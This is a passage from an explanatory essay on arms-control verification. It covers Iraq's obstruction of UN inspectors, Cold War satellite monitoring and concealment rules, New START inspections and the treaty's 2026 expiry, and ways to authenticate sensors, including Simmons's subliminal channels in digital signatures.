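One explanation is that Saddam wanted to deter Iran by making it think he might still have the weapons, so he could not let inspectors prove that he didn't. RFE/RL reported Duelfer's testimony that Iraq had followed a strategy of deliberate ambiguity aimed mainly at Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed.

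The recordings give little support to the theory that Saddam wanted to preserve ambiguity about Iraq's weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for the theory in the recordings, and in one 1998 meeting Saddam assured his colleagues that "we have nothing; not even one screw". In December 2002 he ordered his commanders to cooperate fully, hoping that the UN would report that Iraq was clean, which would have ended the ambiguity. The officers' uncertainty might show only that Saddam kept secrets from them. He may have had a motive he never spoke about, but a theory that relies on one is hard to test.

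The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues instead that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect the people and places that kept him safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019) set out his evidence in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Organization, which handled Saddam's personal security, had also hidden the weapons, so inspectors had good reason to search its offices and question its staff. Inspectors who searched the palaces would also learn how he protected himself.

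Almost all the obstructed visits involved the kind of site where Koblentz's explanation predicts Iraq would resist. A former Special Security officer also told the Survey Group that what the organisation hid before inspections included papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses. The explanation is less useful for the years before 1995, when Iraq had programmes and documents to hide, and for the air force record, which Iraq kept for legal reasons. It fits the opening in 2002 if Saddam had come to fear an invasion more than a coup.

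Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's earlier lies put it in a dilemma. Admitting more would confirm that it had been cheating, and the sanctions would probably stay. But if it admitted nothing, its accounts would remain incomplete and the sanctions would stay anyway. By 2002, a new admission could also strengthen the case for war. An honest answer in 1991 might have done Iraq little harm, but the potential harm grew with each year of lying.

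Iraq's leaders also struggled to make their subordinates obey. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person giving an order cannot fully see or control what the person carrying it out does. In 1991 Kamel said he would tell scientists to hide evidence of the biological programme in their homes. Later the government wanted the papers back and threatened to execute anyone who kept them. An order in 1997 produced rooms full of documents, two years after Iraq had supposedly handed everything over. The weapons industry hid some of its purchases from Iraq's own liaison office because that office was enforcing the UN's rules. In 2001 Saddam asked his weapons minister whether there were any programmes he didn't know about, and the minister thought the question might be a test.

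Much of this testimony comes from detained officials, who had reason to blame others. But a state that trusted its employees to comply would probably not have required repeated written pledges.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the dilemma but argues that Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat persuades only if the target believes compliance will stop the punishment. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons, and in 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The chapter concedes that its argument doesn't explain why he let inspectors return in 2002.

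These accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Koblentz's best explains which sites Iraq kept closed to inspectors after 1995, and the cheater's dilemma best explains why its paperwork remained inconsistent. American policy gave Iraq less and less reason to open the sites or correct the paperwork. Deterrence by doubt adds little, though it was the leading explanation for years after the invasion.

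### When proof is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman generalize from the Iraqi case to explain why states so seldom agree to limit arms. A host has to be open enough for the monitor to detect cheating, but the monitor may also learn from that openness how to attack or outbuild the host. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that watches it, and they report similar results when both sides arm and watch. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the host has no reason to cheat if

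[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the host can gain from the agreement, G is what a new weapon would be worth to it compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, because the host forfeits the benefits of the agreement if the monitor catches it or the finished weapon comes to light. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

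Suppose that Eastland has a 10 per cent chance of success, that trying costs 1 unit, that a weapon would be worth 60 and that the agreement is worth 10. Eastland's expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 units. Its expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), so Westland needs a chance of detecting the programme, τ, of at least about 44 per cent to deter it. If the weapon were worth 90 units, Westland would need about 78 per cent.

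Suppose that any inspection good enough to give Westland more than a 60 per cent chance would also reveal where Eastland's forces are weak, and that Westland would rather exploit those weaknesses than keep the agreement. With the less valuable weapon, the two states can settle on inspections that give Westland a chance of between 44 and 60 per cent. With the more valuable one, no level of inspection is both informative enough for Westland and safe enough for Eastland, so they will not reach an agreement, even if neither wants an arms race and Eastland would have kept its word.

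The gap between the two limits depends on what else the host keeps near the thing being inspected. Iraq was an extreme case because the same organisation guarded the president and had hidden the weapons. But honest democracies have this problem too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then doubt that Britain could defend it. A suspicious inspector could have mistaken this resistance for an attempt to hide military strength.

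Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This is doubtful, because President Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and a perfect inspection might not have changed his mind. Their model also allows a monitor to miss a guilty host but not to suspect an innocent one, and suspecting an innocent host was the mistake that mattered most in 2003.

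### What obstruction can prove

Senior American officials saw Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but this had little effect. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American judgement in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was so good at concealment, analysts expected a lack of direct evidence. That reasoning had some basis in 1995, but by 2002 it meant that finding evidence would confirm the suspicion, while finding none would not weaken it.

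How strongly obstruction suggests cheating depends on how often an honest host would also obstruct. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a host is cheating, and that nine in ten cheats would refuse a particular visit. If only three in ten honest hosts would refuse it, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 75 per cent. If the site is a presidential palace and eight in ten honest hosts would refuse, the chance rises only to about 53 per cent.

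Morić and Korda's view that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of cheating than most inspection findings therefore holds only for sites where an honest host has little else to protect. A refusal to open an animal feed factory should have worried UNSCOM more than a refusal to open Saddam's bedroom. Even signs of active concealment, such as burned papers and freshly swept floors, show only that the host had something to hide, which might be a list of bodyguards rather than evidence of cheating.

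The evidence that did establish violations was more specific than obstruction. Iraq could not convincingly describe an innocent use for calutrons on a truck or for 17 tons of growth medium. A monitor that meets obstruction can look for this kind of evidence elsewhere, or offer a less revealing way to check the site. If the host refuses that as well, the refusal is stronger evidence of a violation than the original obstruction.

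### A regime imposed on a defeated state

Some lessons from Iraq would not help Eastland and Westland. Iraq accepted UNSCOM's powers under an implicit threat of renewed war, and Tucker thought those powers were far more intrusive than any that states would freely negotiate. In July 1992, inspectors waited 17 days to enter the Agriculture Ministry and got in after the Security Council threatened military action. Persistence worked because other states could bomb Baghdad if Iraq kept refusing. A nuclear power that refused entry to its rival's inspectors would not respond to such a threat in the same way.

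With this backing UNSCOM achieved a great deal. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001), a British official who served as an UNSCOM commissioner, reports that it destroyed or made harmless 48 Scuds and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, among other things, and eliminated more than the 1991 bombing had. He also describes how the commission weakened once the Security Council was visibly divided. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what inspectors could do without the Council's support.

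Tracing Iraq's weapons through records may not be a good model for other cases either. Iraq bought its growth medium from companies in countries that were willing to help the inspectors, but a large industrial state could make its own and leave no foreign invoices. Iraq also had to account for every weapon it had ever owned to prove that it had none left, whereas some gaps in the records are tolerable under a treaty that leaves each side with a hundred missiles.

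If American spies misused the inspections, Iraq could complain or block the inspectors, but it could not threaten to misuse inspections of American sites in return. Under reciprocal monitoring, Westland would have to consider that Eastland's inspectors will be visiting its own bases next month. This might restrain both sides, though it also gives both of them secrets to protect.

A reciprocal treaty would also reward compliance differently. Iraq was waiting for a divided Security Council to lift sanctions, and it came to believe that the United States would never agree. Under a reciprocal treaty, Eastland's main reward is that Westland builds no more silos, which Eastland can check with its own satellites.

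## What did the superpowers gain by agreeing not to hide from each other?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and not to hide from them the weapons they had agreed to limit. The promises came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Neither agreement let inspectors into the other country, so each side had to check compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites.

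The Soviet Union had not always tolerated being photographed from above. In 1960 it shot down an American U-2 aircraft that was photographing its missile sites, and at first it condemned satellite photography as an equal violation of international law. It dropped the objection in 1963 and never officially explained why. SIPRI thought it most likely that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. US officials may also have helped by refusing, from 1961 until 1978, to admit publicly that they were photographing Soviet territory from space, which made the photography easier for Soviet leaders to tolerate.

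### What the rules allowed

Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, describes "national technical means" as a polite way of saying "spy satellites" and reproduces the ABM Treaty's rules on them. Each party agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but neither had to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but a party would need to explain a new roof over a silo field. Monitors could therefore look for new concealment by comparing new photographs with old ones.

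The ban on concealment made hiding a site a violation, whatever the site contained. Without it, Westland can object to a tarpaulin in Eastland only if it can show what lies underneath. The ban also makes a tarpaulin stronger evidence of cheating, because fewer honest hosts would use one. If Westland starts with a 50 per cent suspicion and nine in ten cheats would cover a site, a tarpaulin raises that suspicion only to 60 per cent when six in ten honest hosts would also cover it out of military habit. If the ban persuades all but one in ten honest hosts to leave their sites open, the same tarpaulin raises it to 90 per cent. Honest hosts give up some secrecy, and in return the monitor can more easily tell them apart from cheats.

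SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, went further by tying its limits to things a satellite or antenna could observe. Satellites cannot see how many warheads are inside a closed missile, so the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) counted missiles by type. If a type had flown even once with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. Aircraft that resembled bombers were exempt from the limits only if they had visible differences showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to make such changes to 31 tanker aircraft.

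The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries observed it until 1986, according to Morić and Korda.

### Complaining in private

Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which had one commissioner from each side. It could consider alleged violations, "ambiguous" situations and unintended interference with satellites. It had no judge and could not impose a penalty.

Some of its early work concerned innocent activities that looked like violations. In 1973 American analysts spotted Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres, and the United States eventually accepted this after seeing further evidence. Soviet officials complained about shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during construction. The Americans said the shelters kept out the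 weather, but later made them smaller. In 1975 American officials investigated whether Soviet lasers had been dazzling their satellites and concluded that the light came from fires on broken gas pipelines.

The commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, testified in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid and contributed substantially to the commission's success. He was defending his own work, but the shelter case gives his claim some support, since a government can more easily shrink a shelter if nobody announces that it has backed down.

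Because the answers were given in private, outsiders also could not judge whether they were any good. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* listed the special-purpose silos first among alleged Soviet violations of the interim agreement. By the early 1980s the Reagan administration preferred to make its accusations in public.

### Encrypted missile tests

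During a test flight, a missile radios back telemetry, or readings on how it is performing. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union encrypted more and more of its telemetry. According to SIPRI, it started encrypting after learning through espionage how good American satellite monitoring was.

American antennas could still pick up the encrypted signals, so the United States knew the Soviet Union was encrypting them but could not read their content. SALT II treated a missile as a new type if its throw-weight, roughly the weight of everything it could deliver, differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an existing missile. Telemetry was one of the best ways to measure throw-weight. But the same readings also helped to estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit and the Soviet Union had good reason to keep secret.

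The negotiators compromised by letting each side encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The rule also covered other ways of withholding the data, such as recording it on board the missile instead of transmitting it. SIPRI called the test for acceptable encryption poorly defined. It was also awkward to enforce, because the United States could not say exactly which readings it needed without revealing which ones it could intercept. The Soviet Union had never accepted American listening stations in third countries as legitimate national technical means, so it could argue that the treaty did not protect those stations.

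In January 1984 President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule. The START treaty of 1991 eventually remedied the problem with a more exact rule, which banned most encryption of test data and made each side hand over its recordings. Its successor, New START, required the parties to share telemetry from up to five launches a year. This was less information than an eavesdropper might want, but the parties didn't have to argue about what counted as impeding verification.

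### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

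The radar building was too large to hide. The Soviet Union instead lied about its purpose, saying it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The radar's position and direction made little sense for that job, and it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars. The commission could not settle the dispute. Disputes of this kind contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. American members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, and in October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it.

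Satellites had detected the violation six years before the Soviets admitted it. The delay was political, and it ended only when a new Soviet leadership wanted better relations. Soviet officials later explained that planners had chosen the site largely to save money, because a lawful one would have been in the far north, where building was difficult. American officials had correctly identified a violation, but those who saw it as the start of a nationwide missile defence were probably wrong about the motive.

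### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections and no rules about concealment. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. From above, a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like a vaccine plant, whereas few civilian buildings resemble a missile silo.

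The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

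The scale of the programme became clear in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Later visits broke down, and Western experts never got into the main military laboratories.

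It took 17 years and a defector to expose this programme, while satellites found the radar before anyone had switched it on. The absence of verification explains only part of the difference, because even good inspectors would have struggled, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's supposed animal feed factory. But the Soviet side also lost by having no way to check. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991, and defected the following year.

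### Muffled explosions

The longest technical argument about concealment concerned underground nuclear tests. Seismometers can record the shaking from an explosion thousands of kilometres away. In 1959 American scientists calculated that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce much weaker seismic waves. A small American test in 1966 confirmed the effect.

Opponents of a complete test ban argued that a cheat could use this method to make a nuclear test look like a minor earthquake or a mining blast. Early in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

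Supporters of a ban replied that muffling the sound still leaves other traces. A cheat would have to excavate a great deal of rock without being detected by satellite and keep radioactive gas from leaking into the air, with little chance to practise. Seismic networks have also improved greatly, and now include the worldwide system set up for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force. As a result, only fairly small explosions could still be hidden. Whether such tests matter depends on how much a country could learn from them, which experts still dispute.

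The question is still relevant. The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. It kept the ban on interfering with national technical means and also allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. By the time Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to State Department figures in *Fears grow of new nuclear arms race as key U.S.-Russia treaty expires*.

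Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The host first covered the warheads to protect their design, and the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover. Russian inspectors objected that the hard covers on American Trident missiles might hide extra warheads. American inspectors complained about Russia's mobile launchers. After inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to lock it down, and Russia often used the time to drive its launchers away. The treaty allowed mobile launchers to leave on patrol, so this was not necessarily cheating, but it left the inspectors with less to inspect.

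Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. After suspending its participation, Russia also stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States did the same in return. The State Department's report for 2024 judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this judgement rested on national technical means, which include satellites. The estimate was impressive for one made from outside Russia, but the United States could no longer be sure whether Russia was within the limit. Deep Cuts' *New START's Uncertain Future* had predicted fairly high confidence in counts of missiles, launchers and bombers but declining confidence in counts of deployed warheads.

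The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification, but President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). As of December there were no negotiations on a replacement.

Each side can still watch the other with satellites and other sensors, and a 1988 agreement still requires both to give notice of ballistic missile launches. But New START's promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring has lapsed, along with the joint commission that handled disputes. The promise had also protected satellites that warn of an attack. If one of them goes blind now, analysts might suspect that an attack has begun, according to *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of expert interviews from the Council on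 Foreign Relations. In the same interviews, Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, expects the ranges in intelligence estimates to widen and commanders to ask for more weapons as a result.

Space is also becoming less open. Russia has told the United Nations that it will no longer report the military satellites it launches, which breaks a 50-year-old agreement (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). Other countries can still track the satellites, but they will have to work out for themselves which ones are military.

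### Inspection from orbit

Morić and Korda published their proposal in November 2025, three months before New START ended. They assume Russia will not accept regular inspections on its territory for some time. Under the proposal, the two sides would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and renew the promise of non-interference. They would also show their weapons to each other's satellites, which goes further than not hiding them. Morić and Korda call this "cooperative technical means".

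The monitor would choose a silo to check and give the host a time window for opening its door. The host could cover any parts of the interior that the treaty does not limit. It could also make the view clearer by lighting the silo, painting the missile's covering a distinctive colour, or putting a radar reflector in an empty silo. Submarines in port would open their missile hatches in the same way.

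Letting the monitor choose the time and place stops the host from preparing one compliant silo for display. The same would apply to warheads. The monitor would pick a missile, and the host would remove the missile's nose cover and leave the warheads exposed while a satellite passed over. If the monitor named the missile late enough, the crew would not have time to remove any warheads.

Each such check covers only one missile, so the number of checks matters. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and five of them secretly carry extra warheads. If its rival inspects ten missiles a year at random, it has about a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. With 30 inspections, the chance rises to about 84 per cent. Morić and Korda argue that a satellite pass disturbs a base much less than a visit from inspectors, so states might agree to more checks each year. Cloud would prevent some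 of them, since optical satellites cannot see through it.

Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough to read from space. A radar satellite works at night and through cloud, and software would use its images to find and count the aircraft at a base. When the sky cleared, an optical satellite would read the codes to check that each bomber was where the host had declared it. Crews could hide or remove a mobile launcher's markings when it left on patrol, so that the system would not help an enemy find it.

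### Reading disturbed ground

The proposal's most original part deals with warheads in storage, which New START did not limit. A satellite that passes over once a day will usually miss a truck that leaves a bunker at night, but it may be able to detect where the truck has been.

The method uses synthetic aperture radar, which sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. Each echo has a strength and a phase, meaning the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. The phase depends on the distance to the ground. If the ground moves a distance *d* towards or away from the satellite between two passes from the same position, the phase changes by

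Δφ = 4π*d*/λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels the distance twice. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, which is typical of small commercial radar satellites, a movement of one millimetre shifts the phase by about 23 degrees.

A truck's tyres rearrange the sand and gravel on a road, so the echoes from it change irregularly. Software compares the two passes and scores how well the echoes match in each small area, a measure called coherence. Undisturbed ground scores high and appears white in the resulting image, while the truck's route appears as a dark line. Morić and Korda reproduce an image in which this technique revealed military vehicle tracks in fields near Yelnya, Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA already uses a similar comparison to look for undeclared activity between observations at nuclear sites.

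Rain, snow and growing plants also change the echoes, so the method would produce false alarms. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand, which holds its pattern well until something drives over it. The host could instead lay metal chains across the road, since a truck would move them but wind would not. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would slow any removal and require heavy equipment that satellites can see.

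These measures work only if the host also agrees to keep large vehicles away from the bunkers unless it gives notice. Otherwise it could send empty trucks back and forth every day, and new tracks would no longer be evidence that it had moved anything.

### What satellites would miss

Morić and Korda concede that a satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy, but they argue that a host has little reason to display a dummy as a warhead, because it would count against the host's limit. The number on display is therefore the maximum number of real warheads on that missile. This is a good answer for a treaty that only caps deployed warheads. A treaty that required states to destroy warheads would need to authenticate them, because a cheat could otherwise hand over dummies and keep the real ones.

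Small transfers are a more serious gap. Satellites do not yet watch any site continuously, and Morić and Korda accept that a host could probably move a few weapons without anyone noticing. Mobile launchers on patrol would also be hard to count, as they were under New START. An inflatable or a cover inside a silo might mislead analysts even when the images are sharp. Morić and Korda expect larger deceptions to need more and more hidden infrastructure and to become riskier over time. Their argument is therefore strongest for a build-up of hundreds of weapons, which is also the size most likely to matter between two countries that each deploy well over a thousand warheads.

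Others doubt that this is enough. CFR's article maintains that the United States could not confirm Russian compliance without on-site inspections, and reports that some experts consider limits useless without verification. SALT II only partly supports Morić and Korda, because it limited launchers and counted warheads by missile type, so nobody had to look inside a particular missile. Their proposal could use the same rule and assign every missile a fixed number of warheads. Neither side would then have to expose its warheads, but each would know less about how many the other had actually deployed.

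Morić and Korda hope that inspectors could eventually visit sites declared empty of nuclear weapons to confirm that they are, after which satellites could watch for changes. They also suggest cameras with agreed viewing angles, drones that the monitor would fly remotely, and motion sensors on the doors of storage bunkers. The host would supply the drones, and all of this equipment would be on its territory, within reach of its own staff.

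## Can a sensor on a rival's territory be trusted?

Westland's camera at the gate of Eastland's missile factory is within reach of Eastland's staff all year, so authentication has to cover the pictures as well as the camera. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) describes authentication as including a check that the data came from the right device at the right time.

Eastland's own check, certification, has to rule out hidden functions such as recording conversations, but it also gives Eastland an opportunity to cheat. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn that the host may get intrusive access to the equipment, perhaps without the inspector present.

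Whichever side handles the camera last has the advantage, since Eastland could add a switch that freezes the picture and Westland could add a transmitter. Making several identical cameras helps, because each side can pick some at random to dismantle. If Westland had bugged 5 of 20 cameras and Eastland dismantled 5, Eastland would have about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one bug. But this only checks the cameras as Westland built them, and Eastland could still tamper with the one at the gate during its years there.

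Trust is hardest to establish in devices that measure nuclear warheads, because the raw readings could reveal a warhead's design. Engineers have tried information barriers, which process the readings internally and display only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after thirty years of work, no such device had satisfied both the host, who must be willing to let it measure real weapons, and the inspector, who must be highly confident in the result.

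### Who held the equipment under New START

New START dealt with the problem mainly through rules on custody. It used radiation detectors only to let the host prove to inspectors its claim that an object on a missile was not nuclear.

The inspecting side normally supplied the detectors. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* (2010), it first gave the host one example of each model, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse it. The inspecting side could then bring up to three sets to the airport where its inspectors would arrive. The host had eight hours to examine them and could partly dismantle them while the inspecting side watched. The sets then stayed in the host's country in tamper-proof containers, and nobody could access them unless both sides were present.

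When inspectors arrived, they checked the containers for tampering, chose one set and had up to four hours to test it with a small neutron source. If they found tampering on every container, they could use a spare set they had brought.

At the missile base, the host's escorts took the measurements and the inspectors watched. The escorts first measured the background radiation twice and averaged the counts. If the average was *b*, the threshold for comparison was

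*b* + 4√*b*

rounded up to a whole number. Random variation in a count of *b* is typically about √*b*, so background alone would rarely reach the threshold. For a background of 100 counts, the threshold would be 140. A high background makes a weak source harder to notice, so if the average exceeded 450 the escorts normally had to find another spot.

The arrangement was reversed for the satellite navigation receivers used to confirm a silo's position. The host supplied them, and inspectors tested each one at two known points, one of which the inspectors chose. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escorts kept until everyone reached the silo. The host also supplied the camera, and an escort took the photographs after agreeing the view with the inspectors.

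If the inspectors found a broken seal on the receiver case, they recorded it in their report and continued the inspection. A host therefore could not stop an inspection by breaking a seal, but tampering also had no immediate penalty. This probably mattered little for receivers, because silos don't move and satellites can also locate them.

Vavrek and colleagues point out that New START's checks showed whether a detector responded to neutrons but hardly tested the software inside. They describe how a host could exploit such a gap under a future treaty that measured warheads. A host that knew an inspection would take place on Friday between two and three o'clock could alter the software so that the device overcounted gamma rays by 10 per cent during that hour, then present a warhead with 10 per cent of its radioactive material missing. A routine test on Thursday would find nothing wrong, and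 after ten inspections the host would have kept a whole warhead's worth of material. One defence is to test the device with settings, including false clock times, that the host cannot predict.

### Seals, enclosures and signatures

The simplest protection for Westland's camera is a seal across its lid. Each seal has a unique pattern, which inspectors record when they apply it and check on their next visit. If the pattern matches and the seal is undamaged, probably nobody has opened the lid since. But the seal would not show that somebody had drilled through the back of the camera, or that the camera was already faulty when the inspectors sealed it.

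A tamper-indicating enclosure protects the rest of the surface. Drilling or cutting it leaves visible damage or breaks an electrical circuit, which can trigger an alarm or erase the secrets inside. Stations in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network have a locked vault or cabinet with an intrusion switch, and they transmit the switch's state along with their readings, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). In one American design, engineers would lower seismometers down a borehole in a steel tube and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would record the shaking if anyone tried to dig them out.

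The camera also needs to protect its pictures on the way to Westland, usually with a digital signature:

1. After both sides have sealed the camera, it generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the enclosure and a public key that it gives to both sides.
2. For each picture, the camera adds the time and a serial number, then calculates a short "fingerprint" of the whole file.
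3. It combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, and sends this with the file.
4. Westland uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file.

If Eastland alters one pixel, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. If it withholds a picture, Westland will see a gap in the serial numbers. Eastland can still look at every picture before it leaves the country, because the pictures are signed but not encrypted.

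An older method uses one secret key both to create and to check the authentication code, so anyone who can check a message can also forge one. This is a serious drawback when many countries need to check the data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another paper from Sandia, therefore recommended public keys for the test-ban network.

A valid signature shows only that whoever holds the private key signed that exact file. Westland can conclude that the camera signed it only if the key has never left the camera, which depends on the enclosure and the seal. When they design their tests, Vavrek and colleagues cautiously assume that a state with private access could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. They have not shown that states have done this, but if the assumption holds, strong cryptography may depend on a much weaker enclosure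 or seal.

The camera might also sign pictures of a false scene. Eastland could hang a large photograph of an empty road in front of it, and every picture of the photograph would carry a valid signature. Much of the early theory left this problem aside. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), by the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, assumes that both host and monitor are deceitful, but it also assumes that the sensor itself works and deals only with what might happen to the data.

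The test-ban network tries to detect faked signals by comparing stations' signals with one another and looking for sudden changes in background noise. A real earthquake reaches many seismometers at times that fit their distances from it, and a machine shaking the ground beside one of them would not reproduce this pattern. Westland could similarly put a weight sensor under the factory road, because a photograph that fools a camera would not fool the weight sensor.

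### Counting missiles in a thousand silos

In 1978 the United States considered a plan to move about 100 Minuteman missiles by truck among 1,000 silos, so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo. The Soviet Union would need some assurance that there were not 200 missiles, so the plan would let it count them without learning which silos held them.

Under the plan, a sealed sensor in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet cryptographic unit would authenticate the answer. American staff would check that the message contained nothing else and forward it to Moscow. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) explains that the Soviet Union had to be able to verify the signatures, but the United States could not be allowed to forge them.

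Simmons, who worked at Sandia, realised that the signatures themselves could carry hidden messages, which would let the monitoring country cheat. A Soviet unit's signature could reveal which silo it was in, while the Americans who checked the message would see only the agreed answer.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) illustrates the method with a device that encrypts each answer. The host has a decryption key, so it can read the answers before they leave. The host believes the device has one secret encryption key, but it has two. Whichever key the device uses, the message decrypts to the same correct answer. The device uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The receiver knows both keys, so it encrypts the answer with each and sees which result matches the message it received.

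These hidden bits reduce the protection against forgery. In Simmons's example, each message has 48 bits of information and *r* = 16 authentication bits, which must all be zeros after decryption. A forger who sends a random message has a 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, chance that the receiver will accept it. If the sender diverts *l* of the *r* bits to a hidden message, only *r* − *l* are left for authentication, because the receiver now accepts 2ˡ encrypted versions of each answer instead of one. The forger's chance rises to 1 in 2^(*r* − *l*).

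Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Using ten of the 16 authentication bits this way would leave six to protect against forgery, so the United States would have a 1 in 64 chance of forging any one message. The Soviet Union could probably have accepted that risk, because the United States would have to forge 100 "no missile" reports to hide 100 extra missiles, and its chance of forging even five in a row would be less than one in a billion.

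The first hidden channels that Simmons found could carry only a couple of bits. Even two bits would have let the Soviet Union sort the silos into four groups of 250, and later signature schemes left room for far more. In one by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the device has a secret number *u* and chooses a new random number *k* for each message *m*. It calculates *x* from *k* and then finds a *y* for which

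*m* = *ux* + *ky* (mod *p* − 1)

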